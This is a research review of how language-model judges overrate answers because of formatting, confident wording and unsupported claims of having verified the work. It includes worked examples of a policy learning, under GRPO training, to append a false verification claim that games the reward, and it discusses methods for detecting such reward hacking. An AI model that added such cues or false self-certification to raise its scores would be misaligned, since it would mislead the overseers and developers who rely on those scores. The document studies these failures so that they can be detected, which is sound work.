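# Confident tone, formatting and claimed self-verification as cues that inflate the scores of language-model judges

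## What a language-model judge does and what counts as a surface cue

A language-model judge is a language model that grades answers, usually those of another language model. A developer gives it a question, one or two answers and grading instructions, and it returns a score or names the better answer. Judges became common in 2023, when chat assistants were producing long, open-ended answers that programs could not check against an answer key and that were slow and expensive for people to grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers now use judges to rank models in benchmarks and to supply the reward in training, where the scores determine which habits a model keeps.

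A judge reads the whole answer, including much that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Headings, a confident tone and a closing claim to have double-checked the work can all appear in a wrong answer. If these features raise the score, a benchmark overrates the models that use them, and training on those scores makes models use them more.

### How a judge grades

The algebra question "Solve 2(x − 3) = 10" can illustrate the formats. The right answer is x = 8. A model might instead write "2x − 3 = 10, so 2x = 13 and x = 6.5", without multiplying the 3 by 2.

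In pointwise judging, the judge sees the question and this one answer. Zheng and colleagues instructed it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. A sound judge might give this answer a 2. The prompt lists accuracy as just one of six criteria and assigns it no weight. Recent templates are much the same. One in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a single 1–10 rating for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

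In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and returns A, B or a tie. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute number, such as a training reward or a student's mark. The two methods can disagree: the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a judge that scores answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 but does not reliably pick A when it sees them side by side. A pairwise verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, so they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice.

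Rubric grading replaces the overall impression with a list of weighted criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Its attraction, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is that yes-or-no decisions require neither a comparison between answers nor a calibrated number, and that every question can have its own criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compute the reward as

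$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $j$ as met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Negative weights penalise faults. For the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature, one of their rubrics gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7, 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The judge in their training runs, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, returns a bare list of true and false with no explanations.

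A rubric for the algebra question might give +10 for the answer x = 8, +6 for showing the working, +4 for verifying the solution, and −5 for an algebraic error. The positive weights add up to 20. The response that gives x = 6.5 shows its working but makes an algebraic error, so it earns 6 − 5 = 1 point, a reward of 1/20, or 0.05. If the response also says "I have verified this solution and it is correct" and the judge marks the third criterion as met, the reward rises to 5/20, or 0.25, even though the algebra hasn't changed.

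Each of these formats can be used with or without a reference answer, a known correct answer shown to the judge alongside the one it is grading. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of twenty judgments. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it had a reference answer. In one example, a bookshop bill comes to 280 dollars. GPT-4 got this right when given the problem alone, but as a judge it added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295, the figure in one of the answers.

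Twenty judgments by a 2023 model are weak evidence of how often current judges fail. How the model failed is more informative, because a judge without a reference answer has to take some of its evidence about correctness from the text it is grading. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, warn that context easily sways scores when there is no reference. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), references reduce variance and discourage a preference for wordiness. Much of the later evidence is reported as a false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct.

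A rubric provides at most part of what a reference answer would, because some criteria contain the answer ("gives x = 8") and others do not ("verifies the solution"). *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the appeal of rubrics lies in training for domains where verification is otherwise difficult. In those domains, criteria that don't contain the answer are hard to avoid.

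### Three families of cue

A surface cue is a feature that an editor can add to or remove from an answer without changing what the answer claims about the question or whether it is correct. This report covers three kinds of surface cue, confident tone, formatting and claimed self-verification, and an editor could add all of them to the answer x = 6.5.

Formatting covers headings, bullets, numbered steps and bold type. The wrong derivation can appear under the heading "Solution", with its two steps as bullets and the result in bold.

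Confident or authoritative wording includes phrases such as "the answer is clearly 6.5" and appeals to outside authority. As an example of the latter, Ye and colleagues support a sum with a realistic-looking citation to an invented book on basic arithmetic, complete with author, year and page number.

Claimed verification is a statement that the answer has passed a check, is correct or meets the requirements, without any check being shown. It is closely related to self-praise, the term Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* for explicit praise of an answer within the answer itself. Statements about how an answer was produced can have a similar effect. In an illustration by Ye and colleagues, a judge gives a revised answer 7 points on its own and 8 when the judge is also given the original, which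 shows that the answer is a revision.

Bullets can make a long answer easier to use, so a judge instructed to weigh clarity may fairly give credit for them, but it should not treat them as evidence of correctness. Confidence can also carry information. If a model writes "probably" mostly when it is wrong, a judge that marks down "probably" is responding to a real sign of error, at least until the model learns to drop the word. Length complicates all three families of cues, because headings, assurances and claims of checking all make an answer longer, and judges may respond to length itself.

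Surface cues need the most careful definition in the case of verification, because checking an answer is good practice. "Substituting back, 2(8 − 3) = 10" shows the check, so any reader can redo it, and the same check fails for the wrong answer, since 2(6.5 − 3) is 7. "I substituted the value back and it works" only asserts that a check was done, and is just as easy to write when it is false. A model could also fake a shown check by writing "2(6.5 − 3) = 10", but the response would then contain a false equation for the judge to catch.

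Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote this distinction into a grading prompt. They told the judge to give no credit for "unsupported self-certification" and not to penalise completed step-by-step derivations. Where a passage in the answer supports a criterion, the judge has to quote it word for word, and a script confirms that the quotation occurs on the cited line. A self-certifying sentence must not cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer, so a correct derivation still earns credit when such a sentence follows it. Scoring the same answers again under such instructions is called regrading, and it gives a direct estimate of how much of a score was due to the self-certifying claims.

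### What a score is made of

Wang, Hao and colleagues put the problem into one equation. The judge's score for an answer is a sum of three terms:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is a bias term that depends on features of the answer the judge favours, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In the algebra example, the true reward was 0.05 and the claim of verification added a $B$ of 0.20. Noise averages out over many gradings, but a judge that gives too much credit for bold type does so every time. $B$ excludes errors that do not depend on the answer. For example, Xu and colleagues found that judges favour score options at particular positions in a rubric's list. A few random reorderings of the options reduced this error for most models, but reordering the prompt does not remove a cue in the answer itself.

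The equation simplifies by treating a cue as worth the same on every answer. A claim of verification probably counts for more when the judge cannot work out the solution and for less when the error is obvious. In practice, only $J$ is observable. Most open-ended tasks have no direct measure of $r_{\text{true}}$, so $B$ cannot be calculated by subtraction.

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without headings can give a misleading measure of a judge's formatting bias, because the two groups may also differ in quality. Take 50 careful answers and 50 careless ones, and a judge that ignores formatting and gives every careful answer an 8 and every careless one a 4. Suppose 40 of the careful answers use headings but only 10 of the careless ones do. The answers with headings then average 7.2 and the rest 4.8, a gap of 2.4 points even though the judge has no formatting bias. The averages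 can also hide a real bias if weak models use heavy formatting.

Holding the content fixed and changing only the cue isolates the cue's effect. In an early test of wordiness, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Better content cannot explain a preference for the padded answers.

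Editing is difficult, though, because a rewrite tends to change more than the editor intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this in reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to output a single score. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant and vice versa, which should not affect the score. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the first letter became a consonant, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being told to. Their remedy was to rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. That version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero.

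The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under test. On leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison of averages, and Reber and colleagues concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. Any correlation between a cue and a score may therefore be misleading, but the biases are not necessarily imaginary, since GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did choose the padded lists.

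### Training against the judge

An experiment with edited answers shows how a judge responds to a cue added by the edit. Reber and colleagues say it remains unclear how this sensitivity carries over to a model trained on the judge's scores. Such a model produces the cues itself.

The model in training is called the policy. It writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The procedure uses only $J$, so it rewards an increase in $B$ as much as an equal increase in true quality. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues define it as a rise in the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. This strict definition excludes runs in which the answers improve somewhat but the policy also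 learns to praise its own work, even though part of the gain in score is spurious.

Many of the training runs in this literature use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (64 in that paper, 8 in the runs of Wang, Shi and colleagues) and the judge scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage:

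$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Every token of an answer, roughly every word, receives the same advantage, so when an answer scores above average because of its other content, training also reinforces any sentence in it that claims verification.

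Suppose the policy answers the algebra question four times and gets x = 6.5 each time, but one answer includes a claim that it is verified. The rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. The plain answers each get an advantage of −0.58, and the one with the claim gets +1.73. If the claim had added only 0.01 to the reward instead of 0.20, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation generally enlarges the advantages in groups with little variation. In a real run, the judge's noise and other differences between the answers also contribute to the standard deviation, so a very small bias has less effect. Even so, the size of a cue's effect on the score is a poor guide to how strongly training will reinforce the cue.

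How strongly training favors the answer with the false claim also depends on the other answers in the group. If a correct answer that shows its working and earns 0.80 replaces one of the plain wrong answers, the answer with the false claim falls slightly below average, at −0.12, and training discourages it. Training is therefore most likely to reinforce a cue on questions that the policy cannot yet answer, where every attempt is wrong and the cue is the main difference between them.

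When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group's scores do not change the policy. (*OR Else* (2026) notes the small constant in the denominator that prevents a division by zero.) Once every answer contains the cue, the cue's bonus likewise has no effect on the policy, because it is in every score and subtracting the average removes it. The scores stay inflated, but training no longer reinforces the cue.

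Experiments still need to measure how far each family of cue moves a judge's score when the content stays the same. They also need to determine whether a policy that learns to exploit a cue produces a separate cluster of very high-scoring answers or gradually raises the scores of most answers.

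## How to tell a high-score mode from an upward drift

The average score can rise during training because every answer gains a little or because a few answers gain a lot. A developer can filter out exploiting answers if they form a distinct group, but there is no such group to remove if the inflation is spread across all answers.

In an upward drift, most answers gain a small and similar amount, so the whole distribution of scores moves up. In a high-score mode, a share $p$ of the answers comes from a second distribution well above the first, and the other answers score as before. The result is a mixture:

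$$f(s) = (1-p)\,f_H(s) + p\,f_T(s)$$

Here $f_H$ is the distribution of scores for honest answers (those without the exploit), and $f_T$ is the distribution of scores for answers that follow an exploiting template, such as ending with a fixed sentence that claims the answer has been verified.

Suppose honest answers average 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. In case A, every answer gains 1 point. In case B, a quarter of the answers use a template that always scores 10, and the rest stay the same.

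| | Start | Case A (drift) | Case B (mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Median | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Share above 9.5 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 25% |

A training log that records only the mean shows the same gain in both cases. The extra spread in case B comes from the distance between the two groups. If $\Delta$ is that distance, the variance of the mixture is

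$$(1-p)\,\sigma_H^2 + p\,\sigma_T^2 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

which comes to 0.75 + 0 + 3 = 3.75 in the example, and the square root of 3.75 is about 1.9.

### What blurs the difference

A score ceiling can make a drift look like a mode. If the drift continues until the underlying average is 9.5, and the judge gives whole numbers up to 10, half of the answers receive a 10, 34% a 9 and 14% an 8. The top score is the most common one, although every answer has gained the same 3.5 points. Case B, rounded in the same way, has 25% of answers at 10, fewer than 1% at 9 and about 29% at 6. Identifying a high-score mode therefore requires a gap below the top score as well as many answers at it.

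Some judges already give scores near the maximum before any training. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the scores that several judges gave to solutions of research-level maths problems. Two Qwen3 judges put most of their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' ratings with those of workers, includes a Llama judge that gave nearly the same score to everything. Judges like these leave little room for either an upward drift or a high-score mode to appear.

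Accept-or-reject rewards have the opposite problem, because their histogram always has two bars. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the answers, the mean is $a$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, so the spread adds no information to the mean. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide the accepted answers into correct ones and accepted errors, and show that the training objective depends only on their sum. They also prove that the full training record of answers and rewards has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can detect the errors. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other knowledge of what is correct. A person does have such knowledge, and can recognise an error when the judge accepts a single bracket as the answer to a maths problem. Detecting the errors therefore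 requires some outside information, which Moya and colleagues obtain by auditing a sample of the accepted answers.

Adding up scores on many criteria can make an abrupt change in a policy's behaviour look like a gradual drift. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and an honest answer meets each one independently with probability 0.6, honest answers average 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If one added sentence makes the judge always mark a particular criterion as met, it adds 1 point to answers that would have missed that criterion and nothing to the others, for an average gain of 0.4 points. If a quarter of the answers adopt the sentence, the overall average rises by only 0.1 and no second peak appears. The scores seem to drift slightly upward, even though the policy's behaviour has two distinct forms, answers with the sentence and answers without it.

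When a high-score mode takes over completely, the scores have a single peak again. In the example, the standard deviation of the scores is 1 at the start, 2.1 when half of the answers use the template, and 0 when all of them do. A developer who saves answers only from the start and end of a run will see one peak move from 6 to 10.

### Why a template's share grows along an S-shaped curve

A sudden jump in the average score may mean that the policy has just found a better exploit, but it can also happen when the exploit has been there from the start and has always earned the same score.

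Let $p$ again be the template's share, and let $\Delta$ be its advantage in score over the other answers. The average of a large group of answers is then $p\Delta$ above the honest average, so a template answer beats the group's average by $(1-p)\Delta$. Training reinforces the template each time the policy samples it, which happens at rate $p$, and in proportion to this margin. With $k$ standing for the speed of learning,

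$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,\Delta\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for a type that spreads because it is fitter than the average. Growth is slow at first because the policy rarely samples the template, then speeds up. It slows again when almost every answer uses the template, because the template then scores barely above the average. The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow exponentially at a constant rate throughout.

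Suppose the template starts at 1% of answers and its odds double every 10 steps. Its share is 7% at step 30, 39% at step 60 and 91% at step 100. If honest answers always score 6 and template answers always score 10, the average score rises from 6.0 to 6.3 in the first 30 steps and from 6.3 to 9.6 in the next 70.

The replicator equation is a simplification. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), it holds exactly for a variant called natural gradient ascent, while ordinary gradient ascent follows a close relative of it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the version for GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier, with accept-or-reject rewards. When one kind of answer always wins and the other always loses, the winner's share follows

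$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^{3/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gap $\Delta$ has dropped out because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is why a tiny bonus and a large one produced the same advantages in the algebra example. The curve is still S-shaped but has a longer run-up: by this equation, the share takes more time to go from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%.

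A template with a starting share of zero never grows, because training has nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues also find that the dynamics are winner-take-all, meaning that among equally good options, the one most common at the start ends up with the whole share. Two templates that both score 10 would therefore not normally both persist.

These equations describe averages over very many samples. A real group might contain 8 answers, and a template with a 1% share appears in only about 8% of such groups, so chance strongly affects the early phase. This may be one reason why, in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), repeated runs of the same training recipe reached the takeover at different steps, and the starting rate of exploitation did not determine when it happened.

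Because the run-up is long, the measured onset also depends heavily on the threshold. Deng and colleagues place it at the first step where at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, require a rise of 5 percentage points that lasts for two evaluations in a row. For the example template that starts at 1%, the 50% threshold puts the onset at step 67, and the 5-point threshold puts it at about step 30.

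An S-shaped reward curve is not by itself evidence of exploitation. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau in three models trained on ordinary school maths problems. A correct solution method can spread through a policy's answers in the same way as a false claim of verification.

### Tests that separate the two

The most direct test is to sample many answers to the same question from several saved versions of the policy and plot a histogram of the scores for each version. A drift moves the single peak to the right, whereas a high-score mode adds a second peak at a higher score while the old one stays in place. Using one question matters because pooling several can suggest a mode that isn't there or make a real one look like drift. If easy questions average 8 and hard ones 3, the pooled histogram has two peaks without any exploit. If a template takes over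 abruptly on each of 100 questions, but at a different training step on each, the pooled average rises smoothly. The groups of 8 answers that training already produces are too small for this test, because when a quarter of the answers use a template, about 1 group in 10 will not contain it.

A developer who suspects a particular cue can split the scores by whether the answer contains it. In case B, answers with the template average 10 and the others 6 at every stage, and only the template's share changes. Real runs will often mix both patterns, and the split shows how much each contributed. Suppose the template's share goes from 10% to 40% while its score stays at 10, and the other answers improve from 6 to 6.5. The overall average rises from 6.4 to 7.9, with 1.2 points coming from the spread of the template (0.3 × 4) and 0.3 from the improvement in the other answers (0.6 × 0.5).

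As in any comparison of answers with and without a cue, the two groups in this split may also differ in quality. The split also misses templates nobody has thought to look for. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 known families of exploit with rule-based detectors and caution that larger policies may find others.

Regrading each answer with a prompt that tells the judge to ignore the cue shows how far its score drops. In case A, every answer loses about 1 point, while in case B, a quarter of the answers lose several points and the rest lose nothing. Each answer is compared with itself, so differences in honest quality cancel out, and the drops can reveal two groups even where the scores do not. A stricter prompt may lower all scores regardless of the cue, so answers from before training need to be regraded the same way, as a baseline. The drop also has to match the points the cue added, which can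 be confirmed only with answers of known correctness.

Formal tests for two peaks are less helpful than they sound. The bimodality coefficient, which Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) examine in *Good things peak in pairs*, needs only the sample size $n$, the skewness $m_3$ (how lopsided the distribution is) and the excess kurtosis $m_4$ (how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution):

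$$BC = \frac{m_3^2 + 1}{m_4 + 3\,\frac{(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

A bimodality coefficient above 5/9, or about 0.555, suggests two peaks. For large samples, the coefficient is 0.33 in case A and 0.64 in case B, so it classifies both correctly. But Pfister and colleagues show that a lopsided distribution with a single peak can also exceed the threshold, and a score ceiling produces this kind of distribution. For the drift to an underlying average of 9.5, where half of the answers scored 10, the coefficient is 0.58, so the drift would be misclassified as a high-score mode.

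Hartigan's dip test is the usual alternative. *Sparse clusterability* defines its statistic as the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. The test gives a proper significance level, but it misses peaks that lie close together. In simulations with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that two equally large normal groups had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart for the test to detect them reliably. More data would not help much, because two such groups form a single peak when they are 2 standard deviations apart or less. If scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1, a template that adds 2 points could be in half of all answers without creating a second peak. Pfister and colleagues recommend running both tests and inspecting the distribution by eye if they disagree.

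### Evidence from reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from reward models, whose scores have no fixed maximum. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on preference labels from the gold model, optimised policies against a proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the results. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

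They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises and then falls. Under best-of-n it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and a formula chosen on data up to $n$ = 1,000 went on to predict results up to $n$ = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in $d$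 fitted about as well.

Smooth curves like these are weak evidence of drift because they plot averages. The average would also be smooth if a high-score mode spread at different times on different questions. Gao and colleagues add that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that such manipulation might cause "phase changes" that break the trends.

Theory gives a reason to expect drift in some conditions. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence from the starting model times a weight $\lambda$. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{U/\lambda}$, where $U$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If rewards start out normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they stay normally distributed with the same standard deviation,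 but their mean rises by $\sigma^2/\lambda$, which is an upward drift as in case A. The KL divergence is then the square of this shift divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the average reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{KL}$. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this growth in their proxy scores at high divergence.

The KL divergence can be similar for a high-score mode and an upward drift, so it does not distinguish them. The drift in case A has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the usual unit. Raising a template from 1% of answers to 25% produces almost the same gain in score, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats.

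Normal distributions have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers heavy tails, where extreme values become rare more slowly than that. It models the reward as true utility plus an error and proves that if the reward has a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. Such a policy is an extreme case of a high-score mode. It behaves like the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. When those scores are due to error, the average utility hardly changes.

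A policy can raise its average score by at least 1 point by giving answers that score over 1,000 points once in 1,000 times. How far it must move from the original policy to do this depends on the tail of the score distribution. If the original chance of a score above $t$ was $1/t^3$, a heavy tail, these answers had a probability of one in a billion, and raising it to one in a thousand requires a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require about 500 nats.

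The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also showed little sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

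A judge's score does not fit the heavy-tailed case directly because it has a maximum. If honest answers average 6 and the maximum is 10, a template can add at most 4 points to an average answer, so at least a quarter of the answers must use it to raise the overall average by 1 point. Kwa and colleagues list bounding the reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case.

Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed error doesn't carry over to judges either. They show that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if utility has no upper bound and the error is independent of utility. They think the second assumption fails in practice, and suggest that this is why the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell. Some training runs against judges, including those of Lyu and colleagues, have no KL penalty. In those runs, the maximum score limits what one answer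 can gain from a template, but the template can still spread until nearly every answer uses it.

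## Experiments that change only the formatting

Formatting is the easiest surface cue to isolate because an editor can often remove it without rewriting a sentence. Removing bold type or merging a bulleted list into a paragraph leaves every claim in place, so any consistent difference between a judge's verdicts on the formatted and plain versions reflects the bias term $B$.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

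In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied formatting when most research on judge bias was about length. They had small open-weight chat models answer prompts from real users, kept the answers that contained a particular pattern, and made a copy of each without it. Using 200 pairs per pattern, they measured how often a judge preferred the version with the pattern, splitting ties evenly. This rate would be about 50% for a judge that ignores formatting.

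The table gives these win rates, in percent, for GPT-4 Turbo and six preference models. Developers train preference models to score or compare answers, and often use them to provide the reward in training.

| | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 |
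| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo also preferred answers with links, exclamation marks and an opening such as "Sure". These edits isolate the effect of formatting less well, because removing a link deletes information and removing an exclamation mark changes the tone.

The preference models differ widely in the formatting they favour. FsfairX strongly disfavours emojis, while ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, is neutral on lists but not on bold. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove other biases, has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. A judge's formatting preferences seem to depend on its training data, and correcting one bias can make another worse.

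A high win rate shows that a preference is consistent, but it is a poor measure of the preference's size. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for bold type, and random noise in its comparisons of otherwise identical answers has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. It will prefer the bold version in 98% of those pairs. If it instead compares different answers whose quality gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one answer in each pair is put in bold at random, the bold answer will win only 54% of the time.

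Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting outweighed a difference that GPT-4 had recognised. One question asked for the length of the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave the correct 148.51 metres. GPT-4 first preferred the one with more rigorous notation, then switched to the other when bold type was added to it, citing readability. In the second example, a question about the last word spoken at the end of the world, GPT-4 switched to the weaker answer after it gained bold type and a list. These are hand-picked cases with small differences in quality, so they show that formatting can reverse a verdict but not how often it does.

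Zhang and colleagues had no edited pairs judged by people, so they used 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of the answers users preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected, and lists in 38.8% and 31.7%. The gaps were wider in GPT-4's verdicts on the AlpacaEval benchmark, at 42.8% against 16.8% for bold and 61.7% against 50.0% for lists. The comparison is loose because the answers came from different models in the two datasets, and better models may use more bold type. Emojis and links were also slightly more common in the answers people preferred, by about 0.1 percentage points each, compared with 0.6 points for emojis and 0.3 for links in GPT-4's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 likes emojis and links and that people do not, but the human figures are compatible with a weak preference as well as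 with none.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the notation that chat assistants use for headings, bullets and bold. The judges could choose either version or call a tie. Because the content was supposed to match, a tie was always the expected verdict. The style-bias score is

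$$b_{\text{style}} = P(\text{prefers Markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties move it towards zero. A judge that picks Markdown in 80% of cases, picks prose in 10% and declares a tie in 10% scores 0.70.

In Soumik's original pairs, the Markdown version always came first, so a preference for the first answer would have counted as a preference for Markdown. A revision added every pair in reverse order and averaged the results. Position mattered little. When both answers were identical, no judge's preference for one position exceeded 0.04. Most judges had much larger style-bias scores, which varied with the topic.

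| | Overall | Maths | Facts | Coding | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

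Each topic score rests on only 20 judgments, so small differences between topics mean little. But the difference between factual questions and creative writing is large and appears in all five judges. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing and, less clearly, for coding. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would justify some of the credit judges give for formatting.

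To find out whether human readers share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. There were only two readers, one of them designed the study, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the answers. Still, the study's sampling error of about 13 points is too small to explain the gap between the readers and the Gemini models.

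A more serious problem is that the two versions may differ in content. Soumik describes their content as the same but reports no check, and Gemini may have made unrequested changes, as GPT-4o did for Reber and colleagues. If Gemini dropped a step or an example when writing the prose, the style-bias score partly reflects the Markdown version's better content. If the Markdown version was less complete, the score understates the effect of formatting. The human readers would probably have noticed large omissions, but they agreed so little with each other that they could have missed small ones. The exact scores are therefore less certain than the direction of the preference. They also don't show that OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, because Zhang and colleagues removed one pattern at a time from existing answers, while Soumik compared complete rewrites.

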